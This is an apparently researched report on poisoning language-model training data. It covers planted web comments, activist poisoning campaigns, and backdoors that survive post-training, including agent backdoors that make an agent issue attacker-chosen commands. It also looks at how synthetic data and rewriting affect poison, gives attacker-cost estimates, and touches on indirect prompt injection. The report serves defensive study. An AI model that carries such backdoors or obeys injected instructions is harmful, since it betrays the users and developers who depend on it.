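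These uncertainties affect how many attempts an attacker would need, but none suggests a step that would reliably stop the attacker. The estimate therefore supports the conclusion that comments can reach a training corpus, even though the true inclusion probability could easily be several times higher or lower than 0.13%.

### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to curation. The most direct is to remove comments when extracting a page, or filter them more strictly than the main text. Another is to check provenance and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare successive crawls of the same page and flag new comments.

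Removing comments would stop this particular attack wherever the extraction program recognises them, but developers would lose a lot of useful human writing, including the main content of discussion forums. Filtering comments more strictly would preserve more of that writing, but a filter that looks for poor writing would still miss a fluent false claim.

Comparing crawls cannot cover pages that are new to the archive, and most new comments on older pages are honest. Developers could use the comparison to choose which text to examine more closely, but they would still need a way to judge whether it was poisoned.

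Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often someone can post and using moderation tools that detect repeated comments. In the larger scan, 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so a stricter default setting in that program alone could considerably reduce the number of open pages.

Graf and colleagues didn't test how well any of these remedies work. Those that act on the web page or during extraction remove planted comments before a model rewrites the page or uses it as seed text, so they protect the synthetic text as well as the scraped text. None of them helps when a website's owner plants the text.

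### Campaigns against AI systems

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains to poison two image datasets. They found one domain with a new owner and changed images, but the owner was simply showing advertisements. Since then, several groups have openly tried to feed false or damaging material to AI systems.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to poisoned data. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) describes the data as computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's supporters "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to its website. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a milder aim of drawing attention to how vulnerable the systems are.

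The owners of participating websites don't need a comment section, so the first obstacle in the calculation by Graf and colleagues doesn't apply to them. The code would still have to pass a developer's filters, but some methods of preparing web text would then leave the code's errors in place. Nvidia, for example, had a model clean up web pages containing code without changing the code.

Even so, the finding about 250 documents doesn't show that Poison Fountain would work. That finding concerns a backdoor, where every poisoned document teaches the model the same response to the same trigger. Assorted bugs share no such pattern, and ordinary training data already contains plenty of faulty code. Doing general damage would probably take far more material. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can filter the data out. Neither report identifies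 a model that the project has harmed.

The visible effect of r/poisonai, a Reddit community whose members invent false stories for AI systems to repeat, has been on search answers. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* recounts how, in June 2026, the search engine's AI feature told users that Donald Trump and J.D. Vance had died, in a story involving rabies. A fake news site had copied the story from the community, so it appeared to have two sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the community r/poison, says it has 46,000 followers and was created only in January.

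The timing strongly suggests that the false answer came from live search. The Polish news article *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* (Can artificial intelligence be manipulated?), from Forsal.pl, reports that the summary gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death and had appeared within the previous few days. That would leave almost no time to collect the story, train a model on it and release the model.

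The same posts could still enter training data later. According to Forsal.pl, Reddit agreed in 2024 to let Google train models on its users' posts and has a similar agreement with OpenAI. A false story from the community could also become a question with a false answer in a dataset like the Reddit-based one in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, though nobody has shown this has happened.

*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the ranking through live search rather than learning it in training.

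Influencing search also takes much less text. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of research agents, which search the web and write reports with sources. The researchers inserted false recommendations into pages after an agent had retrieved them, so nothing false appeared on the public web. About 13 words got an invented product mentioned in 38% to 51% of the answers. Spreading the message over several sources raised this to as much as 62%. These figures apply only once the agent has found the altered text, and they don't measure what a model would learn from the same words in training.

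The Pravda network is a more serious case because it spreads Russian disinformation. Some researchers call its approach LLM grooming, which means flooding the web with nearly identical false articles to influence AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that popular models repeated the network's narratives in up to 33% of cases around the start of 2025, according to Mateusz Łabuz, a University of Hamburg researcher quoted by Forsal.pl.

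That figure describes chatbots' answers, which may have come from live search, so it cannot show that the network changed any model's training. Publishing many near-copies may also work better on search engines than on training corpora, because deduplication removes repeated documents. Translations and reworded versions would be harder to catch.

To test whether the Pravda network has affected a model's training, researchers would have to exclude live search. They could ask a model without web access about one of the network's false claims, then compare its answers with those of a similar model whose training data predates the claim. If the corpus is open, they could also search the training text. Dolma 3's crawls, which end in 2024, could contain Pravda articles, and a search would show whether any passed the filters. The crawls predate Poison Fountain and r/poisonai, which both began in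 2026.

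## How much poison does it take, and does adding synthetic data dilute it?

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant the simplest backdoor that researchers have tested at scale, and adding clean text barely weakens the attack. Adding synthetic text to a web corpus probably gives little protection against backdoors. Replacing web text with synthetic text helps only in proportion to how much web text the developer removes. Planting a preference in a model also takes very little text, although in some experiments later training removes most of the effect.

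### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the corpus at random positions and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

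The planted behaviour was denial of service. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text is noticeably worse.

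With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor was about as strong in both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on mixtures containing 0.1% to 5% poison. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the mixture.

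The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them were in the same batch of training text. This may be because a model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so grouped examples influenced fewer adjustments. An attacker who plants text across the web would normally avoid this problem, since the documents would be scattered through the training data.

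A likely reason clean text doesn't dilute a backdoor is that it never contains the trigger. The model learns nothing from clean documents about what should follow that string, so they don't counteract what it learns from the poisoned ones.

Searching a corpus for the planted behaviour may not reveal the attack either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues poisoned less than 0.005% of the training tokens and made models learn secret responses that appear nowhere in the training text.

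The figure of 250 comes from tests of simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues note that more complex ones may need more examples. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, while Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion, about 77 times as many. The number of examples needed showed no sign of rising across the corpus sizes they tested, but it could start to rise somewhere between 260 billion and 20 trillion tokens.

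### Which backdoors survive post-training?

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training, so their main result doesn't show that a finished chatbot would keep the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had studied that question a year earlier. They trained five models, with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) were poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

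The denial-of-service attack survived both stages. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, but were no more likely than clean models to do so when it was absent. Context extraction also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack did in clean models. Belief manipulation left a consistent bias at every model size.

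The jailbreaking attack failed. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, but they corrected this explanation in the version published in 2025. The models had never learned to give coherent answers to harmful requests, so safety training had little to remove. The failure is therefore weak evidence that post-training removes backdoors.

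Zhang and colleagues tested lower rates only for denial of service. The attack was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The lowest rate at which it clearly survived was 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, and the next rate they tested below that was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. This roughly fits the result from Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. The agreement is only rough because the documents differed in length and the tests came at different stages.

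The more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive longer post-training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, again with 0.1% poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program rewarded the agent for completing tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

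One version of the trigger was ordinary text that could already be on the target's computer, so the attacker would not have to put it there. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The final figures for the two smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare string that the attacker would have to place in the agent's input worked much less well, reaching 10.5% in the largest agent. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt gives higher figures than allowing one, but an agent in daily use would also encounter the trigger many times.

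Ordinary tests would probably miss this backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Testing the pretrained model alone would not have helped much either. The attack rarely worked at that stage, because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test.

Hu and colleagues also found that poisoned documents stating the planted rule in ordinary prose usually produced a stronger backdoor than example conversations did. These documents are harder to filter because they have no chat markers to look for.

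Later training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted one during supervised fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, until DPO on clean data deactivated the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues had similar success against their language-switching backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and longer fine-tuning reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

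In both cases, the clean examples taught roughly the opposite of the planted behaviour, which may be why they worked. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests might therefore remove a jailbreaking backdoor without knowing it exists. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also teaches models to give coherent answers, and the gibberish backdoor survived it. When the poison enters training may also matter, since Hu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both planted theirs in pretraining.

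### Planted preferences fade more in some experiments than in others

Graf and colleagues tested whether text like their planted comments would change a model's preferences. For each of three comparisons, such as Citroen versus Renault, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured one side. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They then trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

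The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to the answer that favours the attacker's choice. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, with token counts calculated from the training length:

| Parameters | Poison tokens at the 0.001% rate | Shift before fine-tuning, 0.001% rate | Shift before fine-tuning, 0.1% rate | Shift after fine-tuning, 0.1% rate |
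|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the pretrained models shifted by about 20 points whatever their size. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. The largest model's remaining shift of 2.6 points amounts to only one or two of the 60 test questions, so it may be noise.

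The format of the poison also made a difference, mainly after fine-tuning. The figures in the table come from text labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried plain "Q" and "A" labels and unlabelled text, which would be the hardest to filter. All three formats shifted the pretrained models by similar amounts. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled text had no visible effect in the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points), while the "Q" and "A" format still added 2.8 and 2.2 points.

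These results are more reassuring than those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues spread 100 million poison tokens over 100 comparisons, or about 1 million each if divided evenly. Graf and colleagues used about 52 million on a single comparison in their largest model and still found a weaker lasting effect.

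Repetition might explain this result. Graf and colleagues repeated each of 40 short texts roughly 20,000 times to fill 52 million tokens. A model that sees the same sentences so often may memorise them without forming a general preference, and memorised wording may have less influence once fine-tuning changes the format of the conversation. The models' answers to new questions did shift before fine-tuning, which shows that they learned more than the exact wording, but not how firmly they learned it.

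The chat formats also differed. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in the formats of five existing chatbots, and this variety may have helped the preference carry over to a format the poison didn't contain. The two teams also used different fine-tuning data, and Graf and colleagues tested only three comparisons, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. For now, the safest conclusion is that a planted preference can survive post-training, but a large shift in a pretrained model doesn't guarantee a large shift in the chatbot built from it.

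### Adding synthetic text or replacing web text

Adding clean synthetic text to a web corpus doesn't remove any poisoned documents. Doubling the corpus this way would halve the poisoned share, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, much greater dilution made little difference.

Replacing web text does reduce the count. If a developer removes a random fraction f of the web documents and puts clean synthetic text in their place, each poisoned document has a chance of 1 − f of remaining. To get N poisoned documents into the final corpus, an attacker then needs on average

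N / (1 − f)

documents in the original one. With 60% of the web text gone, 250 becomes 250 / 0.4 = 625. An attacker who wants to be 95% sure of keeping at least 250 would need about 680, because chance decides which documents stay. At 30% replacement the average is 357, and at 90% it is 2,500.

Even replacing 60% of the web text would not stop a determined attacker. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment on a page with a comment section has a roughly 4% chance of success. At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 16,000 comments to place 625 documents, compared with 6,300 comments if no text were replaced. To make the attacker post 100 times as many comments, a developer would have to replace 99% of the web text, far more than any documented recipe for large models replaces.

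Repetition can cancel the benefit. A developer who has removed much of the web text may go through the rest several times to fill a training run of fixed length. If each repeat counts as much as a new document, r passes reduce the attacker's requirement to

N / (r(1 − f))

If the developer replaces 60% of the web text and makes 2.5 passes over the rest, the attacker again needs 250 poisoned documents. With four passes, the attacker needs about 156, fewer than if the developer had used the whole web corpus once. These figures assume that a repeated document counts as much as a new one, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. Graf and colleagues' pretrained models learned a preference from 40 texts, which suggests that repeats have some effect.

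Conversely, if a developer uses synthetic text to cut training on the web text from four passes to one, the model's exposure to each poisoned document falls by three quarters, even though every document stays in the corpus.

All of this assumes that the synthetic text contains no poison and that the developer removes web documents at random. In practice, developers are more likely to drop pages with low quality scores, so a false comment under a well-written article would have a better than average chance of staying.

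Synthetic text might help in another way if it comes late in training. After Pythia had learned the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues kept training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches, but the researchers tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

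A long final stage of clean synthetic text could gradually weaken a backdoor in the same way, though they didn't test synthetic text for this purpose. Developers would also have to exclude web pages from that stage, which the Olmo 3 team didn't do.

Continued training can also make the remaining backdoor harder to find. In a related test, the poisoned model at first sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped these switches, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

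Dilution may work better against poison that is meant to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose compared with clean models of the same size. The relative rise approximately followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The exponent a determines how much dilution helps. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage. If it were 0.5, the damage would fall by only about 29%.

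Halder and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models at the same number of training tokens, so the number of poison tokens rose together with their share. Their formula therefore doesn't prove that the share matters rather than the number. But the share plausibly does matter for this kind of damage, because corrupted and clean text train the model toward different predictions of ordinary language, a conflict that doesn't arise with a backdoor.

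### Count or share for planted preferences?

Planted preferences fall somewhere between these cases. Graf and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, but their figures suggest that dilution doesn't work much better against planted preferences than against backdoors. A larger difference would have been plausible, because planted preferences have no trigger and clean text may already discuss the same subject.

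At the fixed poison rate of 0.001%, the shift before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of poison also grew, from about 26,000 to 520,000 tokens, because larger models trained on more text. If only the rate mattered, the shift should have stayed about the same.

A closer test is to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at different rates. In each row below, the larger model trained on roughly ten times as much text as the smaller one:

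| Poison tokens seen | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

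On average, the shift is only about 1.4 points smaller in the larger models, although their poisoned share is a tenth as large. Within one model size, lowering the share from 0.01% to 0.001% also cuts the number of poison tokens, and this reduces the shift by 6.5 to 11.3 points. The number of poison tokens therefore seems to matter more than their share.

This comparison is weaker because model size changes too. Hu and colleagues kept the count and share of poison fixed and still found a much stronger backdoor in larger models. If larger models also learn preferences from fewer examples, that could hide a real effect of dilution. The second row, where the larger model shifted by 4.8 points less, may show some of that effect. A cleaner experiment would train models of the same size on the same poison and different amounts of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did with their two smallest models.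 Graf and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

The topic of the added text probably matters too. Two trillion tokens of synthetic mathematics problems contain almost nothing about cars, so they would not counteract a planted claim about Citroen, but a smaller amount of accurate text comparing car brands might. If so, claims about obscure products or people would be the hardest to dilute, because neither the web nor a generating model is likely to supply much text about them.

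## Does rewriting web pages with a model remove the poison?

Rewriting removes nearly all poison that depends on exact characters, such as gibberish, but leaves most false claims in place. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web documents, about two thirds of the planted claims remained. If the developer also keeps the original pages, as in most documented recipes, rewriting can increase the amount of poison in the corpus.

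### Why developers rewrite web pages

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced WRAP, the rewriting method that Graf and colleagues later tested. They took passages of at most 300 tokens from C4, a web corpus, and used a one-sentence prompt to have Mistral-7B, a small chat model, paraphrase each one. The paraphrases became training text. They kept the passages short because the model often lost information when it rephrased more than 300 tokens at once.

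They tried four styles: English simple enough for a toddler, prose like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and questions with answers. They chose the Wikipedia style because earlier work had found that well-written text is especially useful for training. They added questions and answers because people often ask chatbots questions, and the web contains little text in that form.

The rewriting was meant to save data and computing power. Models trained on C4 together with its rewrites learned about three times as fast as models trained on C4 alone. The rewriting itself also took fairly little computing power. The page supplies the facts, so the rewriting model doesn't need to store them, and even one with 1.8 billion parameters wrote useful paraphrases. But relying on the page for facts is also a security weakness, because anyone who can add text to the page can supply some of them.

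One result suggests that rewriting may correct errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, compared with 34.1% for one trained on the original pages and 40.6% for one trained on both. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions in the pages.

Their other results suggest a simpler explanation. The rewrites behind the 44.0% were in question-and-answer form, like the test. In a smaller experiment, question-and-answer rewrites alone gave 43.0%, while Wikipedia-style rewrites of the same pages gave 36.3%. If the model were correcting errors, both styles should have benefited. A rewriting model can also correct only what it can already identify as false, so it can't correct most invented claims about a new product or an obscure person.

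### What survived in poisoned documents

Graf and colleagues tested the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues used in their pretraining experiments. They planted each kind in at least 257 web documents that had already passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote the documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. A second model judged what was left of the gibberish, the harmful answers and the claims, and a program searched for the exact text in the other two checks.

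| Poison | Documents | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 257 | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Context extraction | 310 | The trigger, followed by a word-for-word repeat of the text before it | 1.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreaking | 300 | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

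As expected, a model asked to rewrite pages in good prose usually dropped the gibberish, the word-for-word repetition and the trigger, which looks like a typing error. Other triggers survived about as often or less often.

A fluent false claim is different, because a good paraphrase keeps it. Suppose a comment says that Citroen makes more comfortable cars than Renault. The model can change the rest of the wording, but it would be paraphrasing badly if it reversed or omitted the comparison. It isn't told to check whether the claim is true, and there is no settled answer about which cars are more comfortable.

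Graf and colleagues don't explain how the other 34.7% of the claims disappeared. The model may have left out the comment, or softened the claim so much that the judge no longer detected it. A more faithful rewriting model would probably keep more of the attackers' claims, along with more of what honest authors wrote. Some developers want faithful rewriting. *RePro* (2025), for example, is subtitled "Training Language Models to Faithfully Recycle the Web for Pretraining".

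The jailbreaking result is less reassuring than the 6.7% suggests. In at least 63% of the documents, the trigger was gone but the harmful answer remained. Losing the trigger removes the backdoor, but the student model still trains on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which can weaken its refusals.

### How many more pages would an attacker need?

If a share s of the poisoned documents survives rewriting, the number of pages on which an attacker must try to plant text is

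N / (p × s)

where N is the number of poisoned documents needed in the final corpus and p is the inclusion probability, about 0.13% for a comment on a randomly chosen page. The table uses N = 250, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The last column assumes that the attacker posts only on pages with comment sections, where the chance of inclusion is about 4%.

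| Poison | Pages chosen at random | Pages with comment sections |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without rewriting | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| False claim | 295,000 | 9,700 |
| Jailbreaking trigger | 2.9 million | 94,000 |
| Gibberish | 16 million | 530,000 |

Rewriting therefore increases the work of planting a false claim by only about half. It increases the work of planting gibberish more than eightyfold, and website owners would be much more likely to notice half a million comments than 6,300. The figure for gibberish is rough because only three of 257 documents survived. The true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.4%, which would put the number of random pages between about 6 million and 80 million.

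These figures assume that the developer discards every original page after rewriting it.

They also assume that a threshold of 250 documents applies to every kind of poison, which is doubtful. That number comes from an experiment with simple backdoors in documents that averaged about 1,700 tokens. A planted comment has only about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 420,000 tokens in the backdoor experiment.

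No experiment has established a threshold for planted preferences. The smallest amount Graf and colleagues tested, equal to about 520 comments, still slightly shifted a model before fine-tuning. The absolute numbers for false claims could therefore be much too low. The increase of about half doesn't depend on the threshold, because it comes only from the survival rate.

### When the original pages stay in the corpus

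Maini and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text. They argued that the student model must also learn to understand typos and messy formatting, which the rewrites lack. Models trained without the originals were much worse at predicting several kinds of real text, including discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) extended this combination of original and rephrased text to German, Italian and Spanish in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*.

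If n poisoned pages stay in the corpus and a model rewrites each of them k times, the expected number of poisoned documents is

n + (s × k × n) = n(1 + sk)

For false claims, s is 0.653. If the developer keeps the originals, one rewrite per page gives about 1.65n poisoned documents, and four give 1 + 0.653 × 4 ≈ 3.6n. With four rewrites, an attacker needs only about 70 poisoned pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final corpus. Discarding the originals doesn't help much if the developer rewrites each page several times, because two rewrites already give 1.3n. For gibberish, the originals plus four rewrites give only 1.05n.

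Rewriting offers some protection when it replaces repetition, but makes the problem worse when it adds to a single pass over the web text. Many developers rewrite pages to avoid repeating them. A developer who wants five documents' worth of training from each page could use the original five times, which exposes the model to each planted claim five times. Using one original and four rewrites reduces that to 3.6 exposures, or about 28% fewer. For gibberish, the number falls from 5 to 1.05.

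The formula also counts each paraphrase as a full poisoned document, but a paraphrase could have a larger or smaller effect than that. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents so that the model would learn the planted rule in many contexts. Rewriting provides some of this variety without extra work by the attacker, but paraphrases of one page still share its subject and most of its content.

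### Does a rewritten claim still influence the student model?

Graf and colleagues checked the rewritten documents for the claim but didn't train a model on them. The form of the rewrite could matter, because in their earlier experiment, question-and-answer labels helped planted claims last through fine-tuning in the two largest models.

In the rewriting test, 34.3% of all documents kept both the claim and its question-and-answer format, so rewriting removed the format from nearly half of the surviving claims. A Wikipedia-style rewrite might therefore weaken a planted claim even when it keeps the meaning.

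Rewriting pages as questions and answers could have the opposite effect, because it could turn a claim that an attacker wrote as ordinary prose into a question and answer. Developers have good reason to choose this style, since it outperformed the Wikipedia style on most of the tests that Maini and colleagues ran and was the only synthetic part of Nemotron-CC that the Olmo 3 team kept. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on the original poison, on Wikipedia-style rewrites and on question-and-answer rewrites, then comparing their preferences after fine-tuning.

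### Rewriting designed as a defence

In the tests so far, the rewriting model received no warning about poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested a rewriting model that received both a warning and examples of safe text. It rewrote fine-tuning data, not web pages, so the results apply only indirectly to pretraining.

For each training item, their method finds the three most similar prompts in a collection of harmless ones. It gives these to the rewriting model as examples, along with the item and an instruction. The instruction says that an attacker has put harmful content into the text and asks for a short, safe version. The rewriting model had 8 billion parameters and had been altered to prevent refusals, presumably so that it would rephrase harmful text instead of declining.

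Halloran and Bhatt give a mathematical argument for the examples. They treat the rewriting model as being in either a benign or a malicious mode, and apply Bayes' rule:

odds of benign mode with examples = odds without examples × P(examples | benign) / P(examples | malicious)

The examples come from a harmless collection, so they are more probable in the benign mode. The last fraction is therefore greater than 1, and the odds improve. The argument assumes that the examples affect the output only by changing these odds. Only an experiment can establish how large the improvement is.

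They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on data containing five known backdoors, one at a time. Each dataset had 800 items, half of them poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing prompts that the model didn't refuse. Their results also include defences that act at other stages. CROW, which changes the fine-tuning process, left the average rate at 68.6%. CleanGen, which filters the model's words as it generates them, lowered it to 49.0% but made the whole process take about seven times as long.

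They also tested poison without a trigger, using 5,000 items of which 2% taught the model to comply with harmful requests. Here the measure is how far the model complied with a standard set of 323 harmful requests. All figures are averages over the four models:

| Treatment of the training data | Success rate of backdoors | Compliance after poisoning without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 74.6% | 69.1% |
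| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a general security instruction | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Rewriting to remove harm, without examples | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Rewriting to remove harm, with examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

As with the web documents, the plain paraphrase disrupted many of the backdoors, which need their triggers, but had little effect on poison whose harm comes from its meaning. For the two Llama models, compliance was slightly higher after paraphrasing than with no defence.

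The examples made the largest difference where there was no trigger, reducing compliance from 59.8% to 31.1%. Against backdoors, adding examples improved the method by only about 10 percentage points. Even the best result did not undo the attack, since the original models complied with an average of 13.1% of the harmful requests before poisoning.

Rewriting did little harm to the models' usefulness. Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a harmless collection of example instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the same four models on the result. Compared with fine-tuning on the original data, the average score on seven standard tests stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points for the others. Most of these tests measure general knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, so scores might not fall even if short, cautious rewrites made a model's answers less detailed.

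Using this method on a web corpus would be harder. Searching for examples and processing them roughly doubled the rewriting time, from 0.57 to 1.13 minutes for the 800 items. The extra time is trivial for fine-tuning, but Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU hours to generate 85 billion tokens even without examples. The instruction would also be wrong for almost every web page, since few contain an attack, and it might distort honest writing about war, crime or medicine.

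The method might not catch a planted preference either. A remark that Citroen is more comfortable than Renault doesn't look like false information or propaganda, which the instruction mentions, and the three most similar harmless texts might well contain sincere opinions about cars.

### Other rewriting models and triggers with meaning

Graf and colleagues tested one rewriting model with one prompt, while developers use many. *RePro* compares its own method with three others: WRAP, ReWire and ProX. ReWire has a 70-billion-parameter model reason about a page before rewriting it, which gives the model more opportunity to question a claim, but also to restore one that a simple paraphrase would have lost. ProX uses a small model to make selected edits and leaves the rest of the page unchanged, so a trigger in an untouched sentence would reach the student model intact. A rewriting model may also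 add its own traits to the text.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers that depend on particular words or symbols from triggers that depend on meaning, such as any question about a certain politician. The second kind would probably survive rewriting, much as a false claim would, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the subject. Halloran and Bhatt's experiments don't settle this, since all five of their backdoors used fixed words or phrases.

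Researchers have also used sentence structure and writing style as triggers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trigger that is a certain type of subordinate clause added to the text. A model that rewrites everything as encyclopaedic prose would probably destroy many of these triggers as a side effect.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in computer-operating agents may be harder to remove. Its most effective version used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger, and many of the poisoned documents stated the planted rule in what looked like routine technical notes. A good paraphrase of a technical note keeps file paths and commands, because changing them would make the note wrong. The backdoor also responded to paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so it might still work if a rewrite changed part of a path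 but kept the company's name.

### Web pages with instructions for the rewriting model

A web page can contain instructions for any model that reads it, such as to ignore its task and do something else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If a rewriting model followed such an instruction, its output would enter the training corpus in place of a paraphrase.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of prompt injection and reviewed the matches to exclude harmless uses, such as articles about the problem. The study confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss unusual wording and other languages. Website operators wrote about 80% of the instructions, and only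 220 came from comments and other user contributions.

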